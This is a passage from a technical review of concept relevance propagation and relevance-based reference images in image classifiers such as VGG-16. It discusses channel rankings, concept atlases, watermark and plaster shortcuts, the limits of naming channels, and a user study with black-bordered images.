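Listing two channels of the same layer acts like a logical OR, because relevance gets through if it arrives at either one. Conditions in different layers act like an AND, because relevance has to pass one mask and then the next. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two channels of a lower layer with a second mask, the conditions "B and $x_2$" leave a relevance of 0, since B passes nothing to $x_2$. "A and $x_2$" leave 1, and "(A or B) and $x_1$" leave 8. Similarly, "dog and fur" selects the relevance that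 starts at the "dog" output and passes through the fur channel.

These operators describe paths through the network, not the contents of the picture. "Dog and fur" doesn't mean that the network needs fur to recognize a dog. An OR can also cancel relevance, because it adds the maps. If one channel's map has a value of 3 at a pixel and another's has −3, the joint map has 0 there.

### Starting from the channel or from the class

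The procedure above starts from a class score, but one can also start from the channel's own activations, as with deep Taylor decomposition, and go straight to step 4. This map shows which parts of the picture activate the channel, regardless of class. The map that starts from the class score shows where the class prediction uses the channel, and whether the channel counts for or against the class.

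The two maps differ only in how much relevance each position of the channel starts with. A channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 positions, so the choice of class can strengthen, weaken or reverse each of 196 overlapping pieces of the map, but it can't change the detail within a piece. A class-specific map may therefore show that "laptop" uses a channel at one end of a desk and not at the other, but it can't show that "laptop" uses the colour the channel detects while "desk" uses the texture.

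When CRP starts from a channel's activations, it traces them back to individual pixels. Network Dissection uses a simpler method, enlarging the channel's small grid to the size of the picture, which blurs it. CRP also works for neurons in fully connected layers, which have no grid to enlarge. Achtibat and colleagues use these maps to highlight the decisive part of each reference image.

### Ranking channels in a picture

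The ranking in step 2 determines which channels a person looks at, so it matters whether the top channels support the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on 250 ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 had classified with a probability above 50%. They set the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant. Zeroing 14 channels lowered the output for the explained class by 85% on average, and zeroing 20 lowered it by 95%. When they started with the least relevant channels instead, the output stayed above 15% of its original value until only four channels were left.

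The top-ranked channels clearly matter, but the experiment did not include a ranking by activation, so it can't show that ranking by relevance works better. A person would also still have many channels to inspect, since it took about 100 to account for 95% of the positive relevance.

In a ResNet, skip connections carry part of the relevance past a layer, so the relevance in a single layer no longer adds up to the whole score. On average, one layer of a ResNet-34 received about 52% of the relevance and another about 0.6%. With every channel in the 0.6% layer switched off, the model still kept over 80% of its original confidence. A channel can therefore rank first in its layer and have almost no effect on the prediction.

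### Regions and concept atlases

A channel's heatmap also gives its relevance within any part of the picture. For a region $\mathcal{I}$, one adds up the scores of the pixels inside it:

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

In the two-channel network, B has more relevance than A at $x_1$ (6 against 2), but A has more at $x_2$ (1 against 0). A channel that ranks low over the whole picture can therefore rank first in a small area. Achtibat and colleagues found an example in a photograph that VGG-16 had classified as a tabby cat. The ordinary heatmap also showed a little relevance on some flowers, but none of the top channels for the whole picture seemed to concern flowers. Within the flower bed, a channel whose reference images show flowerpots ranked first, with 6.1% of the relevance there, and one for pasture ranked second, with 5.4%.

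A concept atlas repeats this comparison across the whole picture. A segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into super-pixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For each super-pixel, the program adds up the relevance of each channel, fills the patch with the colour of the channel with the highest total, and marks the runner-up with dots in a second colour. An optional threshold leaves a patch blank if its average relevance is less than a tenth of the highest average. The atlas can also use single pixels, which shows smaller features but can look noisy.

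For the Northern Flicker, Achtibat and colleagues drew an atlas of five channels from an intermediate layer. They named the channels after looking at reference images and describe the names as subjective. The most relevant channels were "red spot" and "black eyes" at the head, two channels named "dots" across most of the upper body, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction overall, although the ordinary heatmap draws attention to the head. "Red spot" was also the second most relevant channel in part of the tail, where the feathers have an easily overlooked red stripe.

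An atlas makes such details easy to find, but it shows only the two most relevant channels in each patch. A channel that ranks third everywhere never appears, even if its total relevance is high. The colours also don't show whether the top channel is much more relevant than the others or only slightly more.

Researchers can check some findings from channel maps by changing the network. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a man standing in water as "swimming trunks". The five channels most relevant to this classification concerned his upper body, skin and hair, and the water, and none seemed to detect the trunks. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the channels for bare skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly. This test gives stronger evidence than the atlas alone because it doesn't depend on the propagation rules.

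### Tracing a channel to lower channels

The relevance that passes through a channel can also show which channels in the layer below support it. Let $(p,q)$ run over the positions of channel $c$ and $(u,v)$ over the positions of a lower channel $i$. The relevance that $c$ passes to $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow c} = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,c)}$$

Sorting the lower channels by this number gives the strongest contributors to $c$ on that image. Going down another layer takes a new backward pass for each contributor, with one mask on $c$ and another on that contributor. A single pass for all the contributors would add their relevance together two layers down, so the branches could no longer be separated. Following three contributors through each of three steps takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 passes. The result is called an attribution graph in *zennit-crp*, the software that accompanies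 the method. Achtibat and colleagues also call it a concept composition graph.

One of their graphs, for a picture of a brightly coloured bird called a bee-eater, starts from channel 102, which they named "animal on branch", in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They followed the two strongest contributors at each step through the two convolutional layers below. Some of the lower channels seemed to respond to the branch and had names such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby". Others matched the plumage and were named "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". This supports the idea that channel 102 combines an animal's covering with a horizontal support.

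The same method showed that, in a photograph of a leopard, a channel named "animal in dry grassland" relied mostly on lower-layer channels for vegetation but also on one for spots, so its name seems incomplete.

Each graph describes one picture, and a different animal on a different branch might activate channel 102 through other channels. People named the lower channels by looking at reference images, so the graph can't independently confirm channel 102's name. Under z-plus, the graph also leaves out any lower channels that inhibit channel 102. Achtibat and colleagues suggest sorting channels in ascending order of relevance to find contradicting ones, but this can reveal inhibition only under a rule that also passes relevance along negative contributions.

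### Four channels for buttons and keys

The clearest demonstration that a channel's activation and its use can differ comes from four channels in the last convolutional layer (features.40) of a VGG-16 with batch normalization. Achtibat and colleagues first looked for channels that respond alike by computing the cosine between each pair's activation grids on the two channels' reference images. The cosine is 1 if the grids are proportional and 0 if the channels are never active at the same position. They averaged the cosine over each channel's reference images, then averaged the two results.

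One cluster contained channels whose reference images showed typewriter and laptop keys, telephone buttons, dials and roof shingles. Someone judging by activations alone might merge these channels into a single "button" detector. Achtibat and colleagues selected channels 7, 94, 357 and 446, and compared each channel's activation map with its CRP map on photographs of a remote control and a laptop. On each photograph, the four channels' activation maps were partly similar to one another, but their CRP maps were not.

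| Channel | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 94 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | round and angular buttons | little or none | little or none |

Round buttons counted as evidence for a remote control and against a laptop, and keyboard layouts had the opposite effect. Channel 446 was active on both photographs but had little relevance for either class. It was highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

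The reversal also appeared when Achtibat and colleagues explained the "remote control" score on the laptop photograph. This comparison leaves less doubt than one between two photographs, whose activations differ. The activations stayed the same and only the class being explained changed, so no activation map could have shown the difference.

This result depended on using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, which lie directly above features.40. If every layer had used z-plus, a positive class score could not have given any of the four channels negative relevance, so the evidence against each class would not have appeared.

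Achtibat and colleagues did not report directly testing this case by switching off channel 357 to see whether the laptop score falls and the remote-control score rises. They also chose the four channels and the photographs themselves. The case shows convincingly that similar activations need not mean the same use, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Running cost and the one-concept assumption

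Most of the computing happens before anyone asks for an explanation. Fraunhofer HHI likewise divides CRP into preparation, which a user performs once, and a step for each prediction. Achtibat and colleagues measured the time on two graphics cards, using all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

| Task | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reference images for all channels, once | 27 min | 21 min |
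| Compute masks for the reference images, once | 50 min | 28 min |
| Rank channels for one picture and map the leading ones | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Map all 512 channels of one layer for one picture | 11.6 s | 8 s |

The first task grows with the number of images, and the second with the number of channels times the number of reference images per channel. An atlas rarely needs all 512 maps, so the last row is close to an upper limit for one layer of this network. The human effort is much greater, since somebody still has to interpret the images for every channel of interest.

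All of these tools treat one channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues adopt this as a simplification and cite earlier work that found polysemantic channels to be rare in ImageNet models. They also expect that several channels will often encode a concept together. If five channels share a concept and each has 2% of the relevance, all five rank below a single channel with 5%, although together they have twice as much.

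The mask partly solves this problem, because it can select a group of channels instead of one and produce their joint map and total relevance. But the user has to know which channels belong together. Grouping by similar activations would have put channels 7 and 357 in the same set, and their opposite contributions on the laptop photograph would have partly cancelled.

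## Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation, 2022 to 2023

A CRP map shows where in a picture the model uses a channel, but a person still needs example images to name what the channel detects. Achtibat and colleagues named the four button and key channels from reference images ranked by relevance. They call this method relevance maximization, or RelMax, and propose it as a complement to ActMax. RelMax is meant to answer a different question: "How, and for which samples, does the model use the neuron in practice?"

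### Ranking images by relevance

RelMax sorts a dataset just as ActMax does and changes only the score. For each image $x$, one runs LRP from a class score down to the channel's layer and records the relevance $R_i(x \mid \theta)$ at every position $i$ of the channel. As with activations, these values can be combined by taking the sum or the maximum:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \qquad\qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

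The sum is the channel's total relevance on the image, and the maximum is its highest relevance at any single position. One backward pass per image is enough to score every channel.

Relevance always refers to an output, so the user must choose a class to explain for each image. When searching over all classes, Achtibat and colleagues explain each image's true label. One can also explain the predicted class, or explain the same class on every image, which requires no labels and shows how the model uses the channel for that class. For channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the ranking over all classes returned many different objects, though red seemed to matter. Separate rankings for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", the three classes that relied on the channel most, showed berries, red stripes and the red growths on a hen's head.

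ActMax can also be limited to photographs labelled "hen". But a high activation on such a photograph may come from another object in it, or may lower the model's score for "hen".

### How the two rankings come apart

Achtibat and colleagues explain the difference with two features that feed one ReLU neuron, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, the neuron computes

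$$y = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose three images produce the activations below, and the relevance of $y$ equals its value.

| Activations $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output $y$ | Relevance of $x_1$, basic rule | Relevance of $x_1$, z-plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

ActMax would represent feature 1 with the first image, where the feature's activation is 5. But feature 2 is even stronger there, so the neuron stays off and feature 1 has no effect on anything above it. On the third image the neuron outputs 2, and the basic rule gives feature 1 a relevance of (3/2) × 2 = 3.

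The ranking also depends on the LRP rule. Under the basic rule, the relevance of feature 1 equals its activation whenever the neuron is on, so the ranking is the same as ActMax without the images that leave the neuron off, and the second image comes first. Under z-plus, feature 1 receives all of the neuron's relevance, so the images are ranked by $y$ and the third comes first. Achtibat and colleagues use z-plus in nearly all convolutional layers.

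A real channel feeds many neurons. If another neuron computed $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and also had a relevance equal to its value, feature 1 would receive a relevance of 5 through it on the first image. Images that strongly activate a channel but give it no relevance should therefore be rare. How far the rankings by activation and by relevance diverge in a trained network has to be measured.

Achtibat and colleagues measured how activation correlates with relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. Across the neurons of one channel, which are its positions in the grid, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.111. For one strongly activating neuron across many images, the correlation was 0.547.

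The correlation of 0.547 is more informative here because RelMax ranks images, not positions. It means activation accounts for about 30% of the variation in that neuron's relevance, so the two are related but far from interchangeable. However, each figure comes from a single example, and neither measures the sum or maximum over a whole channel, which the rankings use.

### Reptile scales and yellow feathers

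Channel 350, in the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG-16, responds to both cars and coarse patterns. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a rough surface. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight were vehicles, such as "ambulance" and "fire truck", and the other two were "banana" and "artichoke". The three classes with the highest relevance were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and their images were mostly grey. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the model uses the pattern detector mainly for reptiles and that strong colour is less important than the most activating images suggest.

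They support this with the top image from each ranking. For the alligator photograph that RelMax ranked first, channel 350 was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. For the ambulance photograph that ActMax ranked first, the same channel was 27th, with 0.8%.

The comparison is partly circular, because RelMax selected the alligator photograph for the channel's high relevance. A share of 0.8% also isn't negligible in a layer of 512 channels, where the average is about 0.2%. Achtibat and colleagues say that the channel made no significant contribution to the ambulance prediction and cite their experiment on switching off channels. But they averaged those results over 250 photographs and tested three other layers, so the experiment doesn't establish how much channel 350 contributed to this prediction. Switching off the channel for both photographs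 would test the claim directly.

A second case comes from the first layer of a ResNet-34 that classifies birds. Channels 55 and 38 both activate most strongly on green images, but the most relevant images for channel 55 are yellow. On a photograph with green and yellow areas, both channels respond strongly to the green, but relevance is highest on a green patch for channel 38 and on a yellow patch for channel 55.

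This case can be checked without either ranking, because first-layer filters multiply the colours of the pixels directly and their weights therefore show which colours activate them. Both filters have large weights for green, but channel 38 strongly suppresses red and channel 55 suppresses blue. Yellow on a screen is red plus green without blue, so it should activate channel 55 but not channel 38. Achtibat and colleagues confirmed this with uniformly coloured patches of 7 × 7 pixels, the size of the filter. Adding red to a green patch sharply reduced the activation of channel 38 and barely changed that of channel 55.

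The weights support yellow, but they don't rule out green. Suppose a channel computed $G - B - 0.1R$, with each colour between 0 and 1. Pure green would give 1.0 and yellow 0.9, so green images would fill the top of an activation ranking even though the channel responds almost equally to yellow. RelMax would rank yellow images higher if yellow feathers help identify more of the birds in the dataset. "Green or yellow, but not blue" describes such a channel better than either set of images alone.

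### Watermarks on photographs of safes

Achtibat and colleagues made the most useful discovery with RelMax in a version of VGG-16 with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training and use. In a photograph from the ImageNet class "safe", the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle that contained a watermark. They then ranked the channels of the layer features.30 by relevance within that band. The top channels included 361, 203 and 454.

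The most activating (ActMax) images for these channels suggested white strokes, and none of those for the top six channels pointed to watermarks. For channel 361, the ActMax images included spider webs and whiskers, while the images chosen by relevance (RelMax) mostly showed written characters.

Achtibat and colleagues looked for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant. They found similar watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The model had learned to treat the lettering as evidence for these classes. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The same channel also helped the model recognize a puma by its whiskers and a spider web by its threads. Removing the channel could therefore make the model worse at recognizing other classes,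 so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the affected classes separately.

To find out how much the "safe" prediction depended on the watermark, they set the 20 channels most relevant in that region to zero, one after another, and recorded the model's confidence in its top four classes. The channels contributed to the prediction, but the model could still recognize the safe from other features.

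Unlike most results in this field, the watermarks can be checked by looking at the photographs. The RelMax images revealed a flaw in the training data that the ActMax images did not show, which is good evidence that RelMax is useful for debugging.

Switching off the channels is weaker evidence that "lettering" is the correct name for channel 361. Thin white letters are made of thin white lines, and so are whiskers and webs. "Thin white lines" covers everything the channel was found to detect, while "lettering" describes its most prominent use. The "safe" score would drop whichever name was correct, so the experiment can't decide between them. It also removed up to 20 channels together on one photograph, so it doesn't show how much channel 361 contributed.

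Achtibat and colleagues tested another suspected shortcut in a VGG-16 they had trained to classify skin lesions. They identified channel 248 in the last convolutional layer as a detector of the colourful plasters that appear in many of the dataset's photographs. They copied the layer's activations from the area of a plaster into the same layer for 160 photographs without one. The score for benign moles rose more than the score for any other class, and channel 248 became more relevant. Replacing the plaster's activations with those of plain skin in 25 other photographs had the opposite effect.

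This shows convincingly that plasters influence the classifier. But the procedure replaced the activations of all channels in that area, so it can't show how much of the effect passed through channel 248. It also doesn't compare the two ways of choosing reference images, since both might select images of plasters for a channel that responds to them.

### Agreement between the sum and the maximum

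The choice between the sum and the maximum can greatly change what ActMax shows. Achtibat and colleagues give two examples from the last two convolutional layers of VGG-16:

| Channel | Sum of activations | Maximum activation | Sum of relevance | Maximum relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | sea scenes | mostly dog legs with long fur | sea scenes | sea scenes |
| 126 | round shapes, orange colour | bow ties and neckties | bow ties and neckties | bow ties and neckties |

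They attribute the odd results to the size of the pattern, since the maximum can misrepresent a widespread pattern such as water and the sum can misrepresent a small one such as a bow tie. ActMax therefore works best when the target suits the pattern's size, but one doesn't know that size before decoding the channel.

To see whether this holds more generally, they measured how much the reference sets overlap in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using 8 and 32 images per channel. The two RelMax sets generally overlapped more than the two ActMax sets. Overlap was low for both methods in the early layers, but it means little there. If a channel detects red stripes, which appear in thousands of images, two sets can show the same pattern without sharing any images.

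The same experiment compared the image sets chosen by ActMax and RelMax. The sets were more alike under the sum than under the maximum, but their overlap was still below 0.3. If this is the fraction of images that two sets share, fewer than ten of 32 images appeared in both. Two unrelated rankings of a large dataset would share almost none, so activation and relevance lead to related images, but someone who looks at only one set misses most of the other.

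A method that always returned the same eight photographs would be perfectly stable, so stability does not show that a method is correct. RelMax may also be stable for a reason that has little to do with better decoding. As Achtibat and colleagues note, it draws on the limited set of images for which the channel helped the classification. If most of those images come from a few classes, both targets will find them. The classes with the highest average relevance for channel 323 include "scuba diver", "sea snake" and "tiger shark". Photographs from these classes would suggest a maritime theme whether the channel detected water texture, a shade of blue or something else they share.

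### Whether relevance is more accurate

Achtibat and colleagues write that examples selected by relevance "are guaranteed to play an important role in the model's decision process". This is too strong, because every channel has a most relevant image, including the channels in the ResNet-34 layer that received only about 0.6% of the relevance on average. An image can therefore rank first for a channel that barely affects the prediction. The guarantee also depends on LRP measuring a channel's contribution correctly.

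Testing accuracy would require channels whose meaning is already known, and Achtibat and colleagues had none. They chose the cases themselves, judged most of them by eye, and acknowledge that it is difficult to measure which method explains a channel better. Their user study can't be used to compare the methods either, because no participants saw ActMax images.

Language models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues call it impractical to create ground-truth annotations for neurons. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying class units, whose intended meaning is known, but those units can't be used to compare ActMax with RelMax. When LRP explains the "cat" score, the relevance of the "cat" unit is its activation, so both methods rank the images in the same order.

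#### Confident predictions

RelMax favours images that the model classifies with high confidence, because LRP starts from the class score and a higher score means more relevance to distribute. Suppose a channel receives 3% of a score of 20 on one image and 5% of a score of 10 on another. Its relevance is 0.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so the first ranks higher even though the channel receives a larger share of the score on the second.

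Achtibat and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the images resemble the training data, since confidence filters out pictures the model doesn't handle well. It becomes a problem with unfamiliar images. When they added ImageNet photographs to the bird dataset, the unnormalized ranking favoured bird photographs from the original data. So they also tried dividing each channel's relevance by the total absolute relevance in its layer, which brought more of the added photographs into the reference sets.

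A more recent proposal builds normalization into the definition of relevance. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, a team that includes two of LRP's inventors, treat relevance much like probability. They assign it to paths through the network, with values that can be negative but always sum to one. A channel's relevance is the sum over all paths that pass through it. They mainly aim to make scores comparable between layers, but ranking images by such a score would also remove the effect of a high class score. In the example above, the second image would rank first.

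Normalizing the relevance score can change which images count as "most relevant" to a channel, and so how the channel is decoded. The unnormalized score selects images on which the channel adds a large amount to the output, while the normalized score selects images on which the prediction depends relatively heavily on the channel.

#### Errors inherited from LRP

Any fault in the relevance scores also affects the choice of images. Channel 55, for example, is in the first layer of a ResNet-34, so relevance has to pass through all the later convolutional layers to reach it, and the composite uses z-plus in those layers. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues found could make the channel's relevance depend very little on the class. The ranking might still favour yellow birds, because activations differ from image to image, but it would be poor evidence of how the model uses the channel to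 recognise a particular species.

LRP can also assign different relevances in two networks that compute the same function. Achtibat and colleagues therefore merge batch normalization into a neighbouring layer, a step called canonization, before computing relevance. Canonization leaves the predictions unchanged but can considerably improve the explanations. Skipping it may produce different reference images from the same model.

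A third problem is that RelMax sorts images by relevance in descending order, so it finds those where a channel supports the chosen class and misses those where the channel mainly counts against another class. In the invented bus, cat and bird classifier, channel 5 added 0.4 to the bus score but lowered the cat score by 6.0. If the photograph is labelled "bus", RelMax gives the channel a relevance of only 0.4. Finding the larger effect on the cat score would require explaining "cat" on photographs of buses and looking at the most negative values. Even that may fail in deeper networks that use z-plus between the channel and the output, because z-plus ignores negative contributions.

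#### Response and use

ActMax selects the images that activate a channel most strongly, while RelMax selects those in which, according to LRP, the channel most supports a class. The evidence supports choosing RelMax to find a shortcut such as the watermarks, but it does not show that RelMax is more accurate in general. ActMax may well be better for predicting whether a channel will activate on a new photograph, since it ranks images by activation.

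Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of images, but warn that the most activating ones can be extreme or misleading. For channel 55, the two sets together suggest green and yellow, which agrees with the filter's weights. The sets are also informative when they differ. For channel 361, the ActMax images showed the general pattern, and the RelMax images showed one way the model exploited it.

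### Later work and a fair comparison

Searches up to October 2026 found no independent study comparing ActMax and RelMax reference images. Several later methods either combine activation and relevance or still use activation alone.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes using CRP scores to filter for images in which a concept is both present and relevant. This could remove images like the first one in the two-feature example, which activated a feature but didn't affect the output through it. *VITAL* (2025), a method for synthesizing images, multiplies activations by LRP relevance because photographs also activate features unrelated to the neuron under study, such as those in the background. This supports the general argument that activation alone can mislead. But it doesn't test RelMax, because the relevance in VITAL measures what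 contributes to the studied neuron, not what that neuron contributes to a class.

Some methods still select example images by activation. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) takes the 20 images that most activate each neuron, then proposes and checks a description.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, suggests how a comparison might work. It criticizes tests that ignore whether a concept also appears in images that barely activate the neuron. Someone shown eight photographs of bow ties, for instance, can't tell how many other bow ties leave the channel inactive. ActMax and RelMax share this weakness because both show only the top-ranked images. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use a sample of images to estimate the correlation between a concept's presence and the neuron's activation across the whole dataset.

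However, that measure would favour names based on activation if it were applied to ActMax and RelMax, and replacing activation with relevance would favour RelMax. In a fairer test of use, people would name the same channels from either set of images, then use those names to predict how much the class score falls on new photographs when the channel is switched off. The drop can be measured without LRP, so neither method would be graded by its own criterion.

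## What the human observer still has to do, 2022 to 2023

ActMax and RelMax both produce a row of photographs, which a person then has to interpret and give a name such as "red spot". Achtibat and colleagues define a concept as what someone arrives at by generalizing from particular examples. Pictures of a clock and a ball, for instance, can both illustrate roundness. They state that the observer must abstract the concept from the images, that the meaning people assign to a channel is often subjective, and that people can misread the channel.

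### From a row of images to "red spot"

When the researchers explained the photograph of the Northern Flicker, they gave the name "red spot" to channel 10 in an intermediate layer of their bird classifier. To interpret a channel this way, the observer first looks at its heatmap on the photograph, which for channel 10 highlights the head. The observer then looks for a common theme in the reference images, where a mask has blacked out everything except the relevant parts. For channel 10, the visible parts are all red. The concept atlas can confirm where in the photograph the channel ranks first or second. From this evidence, the observer concludes how the model uses the channel, and then moves on to the next one.

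The observer has to choose how many images to look at. Achtibat and colleagues usually show eight per channel, and sometimes four or twelve. Suppose a channel responds to two things, and 80% of its top-ranked images show the first. If the images were independent draws, there would be a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance that all eight show the first thing and the observer misses the second. With 32 images, the chance falls below 0.1%. But a larger and more varied set can make the common theme harder to find.

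The reference images usually have more than one thing in common, so the observer has to pick one. In a late layer of the bird classifier, channel 430 was among the five most relevant for a photograph of a Gray Catbird. Its reference images suggested grey birds but also straight lines, because many of the birds had long, straight beaks.

The name an observer chooses for a channel can affect what people conclude about a model. In a network trained to classify faces as male or female, the heatmap for one correctly classified woman showed evidence against "female" around her collar. Someone with only the heatmap might blame the striking yellow colour. After looking at the reference images for two of the channels involved, Achtibat and colleagues named both "shirt collars" and concluded that the model associates such clothing with men. They add that collars often appear with ties and male-looking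 chins, so "tie" or "chin" might fit the same images. A developer would correct a reliance on clothing differently from a reliance on face shape. Achtibat and colleagues offer the case as a brief demonstration and report no test in which they removed the collar.

The observer also decides how general a channel's name should be. In different passages, Achtibat and colleagues describe channel 281 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 as detecting "cat-like features", "a cat head and fur pattern", and the faces and fur of house cats. A lynx would fit the first description but not the last.

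Four other channels in the same layer all respond to the legs of dogs and other animals. "Dog legs" describes each of them correctly but doesn't distinguish them, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest finer descriptions:

| | Long-haired | Short-haired |
|---|---|---|
| Bright fur | channel 328 | channel 282 |
| Darker fur | channel 139 | channel 359 |

If these descriptions are right, the model should rely mostly on channel 139 for a brown, long-haired dog. But for a dog they describe this way, the researchers report that the model relied strongly on channels 282 and 359, the two short-hair channels. For a bright, short-haired dog, channel 282 was important, as expected, but so was channel 328. Perhaps the first dog's legs had shorter hair than the rest of its body, or the finer descriptions are partly wrong. The vaguer name would have avoided this conflict only because it predicts less.

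Finally, the observer has to decide whether a set of images shows one concept or several. A channel for apples may respond to red, green and halved apples, which are different appearances of one thing. Achtibat and colleagues call channel 350 polysemantic because it responds to cars and coarse patterns. They treat "lizard legs and heads" as one concept, although that name also joins two things. The phrase "thin white lines" covers the whiskers, webs and lettering that channel 361 responds to, but an observer who did not think of that phrase might report three concepts. Achtibat and colleagues give no rule for telling one concept from several, so the count depends partly on whether the observer can find one phrase that fits all the images.

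### Cropping and masking the images

Much of a whole image has nothing to do with the channel, so Achtibat and colleagues crop each reference image to the receptive field of the channel's most active or most relevant neuron. The receptive field is the part of the image that can influence the neuron. In the small bus, cat and bird classifier, it is 3 × 3 pixels for a neuron in the first layer and 5 × 5 for one in the second.

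A backward pass from a neuron identifies its receptive field. The pass uses the flat rule, which ignores the weights, and every pixel that receives any relevance belongs to the field. Fields near the edge of the image can be smaller because some of the neuron's inputs are padding.

Cropping sets an upper limit on the size of the pattern. It helps most in early layers, where receptive fields are small. In late layers the fields can cover most of the picture, and the field of a neuron in a fully connected layer covers all of it.

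Achtibat and colleagues narrow the view further by masking the cropped image. They compute a CRP heatmap starting from the channel's response to the crop, smooth it, and black out every part of the crop where the smoothed heatmap is below 40% of its maximum.

The authors show why heatmaps are useful with a set of images that includes a bird with a red dot on its head and a drill throwing off a blue spark. An observer may well focus on the dot and the spark, and the authors say in a footnote that they certainly did and were misled. The heatmaps instead highlighted stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks to the right of the drill. In an image of a field of flowers, another channel had responded to red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. Both channels' image sets came from rankings by activation, so such aids work equally well with ActMax.

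The choice of a 40% threshold favours small, bright details. In the earlier example of a dog, the fur had three times the total relevance of the eye, but each fur pixel was only a tenth as bright as an eye pixel. If one channel's heatmap looked like that, masking at 40% would hide the fur and leave the eye, and an observer would name the channel after the eye, even though the fur contributed more.

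Even a well-placed mask shows the observer only where to look. If it leaves a round red berry visible, the channel may be responding to the berry's colour, shape or texture. The convergence results for z-plus also suggest that, for late channels, the detail within the highlighted area may come from the layers below. The observer still has to compare several masked images and find the property they share.

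### Changing the pool of images

The observer can also use RelMax to rank images separately for each class, which makes each set less varied and allows the sets to be compared. The sets for strawberries, ambulances and hens suggested "red" for channel 457. Channel 209 in the same layer was most relevant on average for "thimble", "limpkin" (a wading bird) and "chain mail". The ranking across all classes had returned many kinds of object, but Achtibat and colleagues saw a regular texture of dots in the three separate sets.

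This works because the surroundings differ between classes. Photographs of chain mail share metal, rings and a regular pattern, and those of limpkins share feathers, water and a regular pattern, so only the pattern is common to both. With chain mail alone, every feature typical of it would remain a candidate.

The observer chooses how many classes to examine, though, and three sets can miss a use of the channel that appears only in a fourth. The sets may also have nothing obvious in common. In a small network trained on pictures of clothing, channel 1 of one layer detected thin trouser legs for one class and handles for "bag". Achtibat and colleagues describe it as a detector of thin lines, but someone who wanted to know how the model recognizes bags might prefer the label "handles".

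The bird classifier has the opposite problem, because its images are too similar. Its reference sets often show whole birds of the same species, which share many features at once, and a person who knows little about birds may not know which to pick. Achtibat and colleagues therefore added photographs from ImageNet. With the larger pool, they could name channel 10 "red spot" and channel 130 "dots", a texture of dots about three pixels across. (One of their captions swaps the two names.)

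A channel that responds to dots on both a bird and an unrelated object probably doesn't depend on the bird. But the classifier never learned to handle the added photographs and can only assign them to bird species, so their relevance is computed for a class that is usually wrong. Normalizing relevance in each layer brings more of these photographs into the sets, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that it also removes the filter that the model's confidence provides. An observer who relies on the added images may choose a name that describes the channel's response well but is broader than the channel's role in classifying birds.

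### Channels that resist a name

Some channels remained unclear even with these aids. On a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in a late layer of VGG-16 pointed to the face, but Achtibat and colleagues could not tell what each one detected. Three might have responded to the fur, the eye or both. The fifth seemed to represent a tapered shape with no obvious connection to a koala. On a photograph of a lampshade, several channels might have responded to its brushy texture, its warm colour or the texture of its lower edge.

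They suggest several causes: channels that duplicate one another, concepts that are too abstract or mixed, reference images with too little variety, and heatmaps that do not clearly highlight one place. They also stress that a network need not divide up the world as people do. In their experience, concepts were more distinct in more accurate models, and in VGG-like networks than in ResNets.

Even when the images are clear, looking through them takes time. About 100 channels account for 95% of the positive relevance in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so at eight images per channel, an observer would have to look at about 800 images. Achtibat and colleagues needed to switch off far fewer channels to destroy a prediction, so an observer could reasonably stop earlier. They recommend starting in the higher layers, where concepts tend to be more specific to a class, but expect that a program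 will have to summarize the many interactions between channels before people can examine them.

### The black-border study

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in September 2022 to test whether these explanations help people. They took two VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and trained each for one more round. In the first network's training data, only images from 30 randomly chosen classes had a thick black border, so the border became a clue to those classes. In the second network's training data, every image had the border, so it didn't help tell classes apart.

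They then put the border on test images and chose examples with a clear difference. In the examples for the first network, cropping out the border lowered the class score by at least 20%, and by 31.2% on average. In the examples for the second network, cropping it out changed the score by less than 2%.

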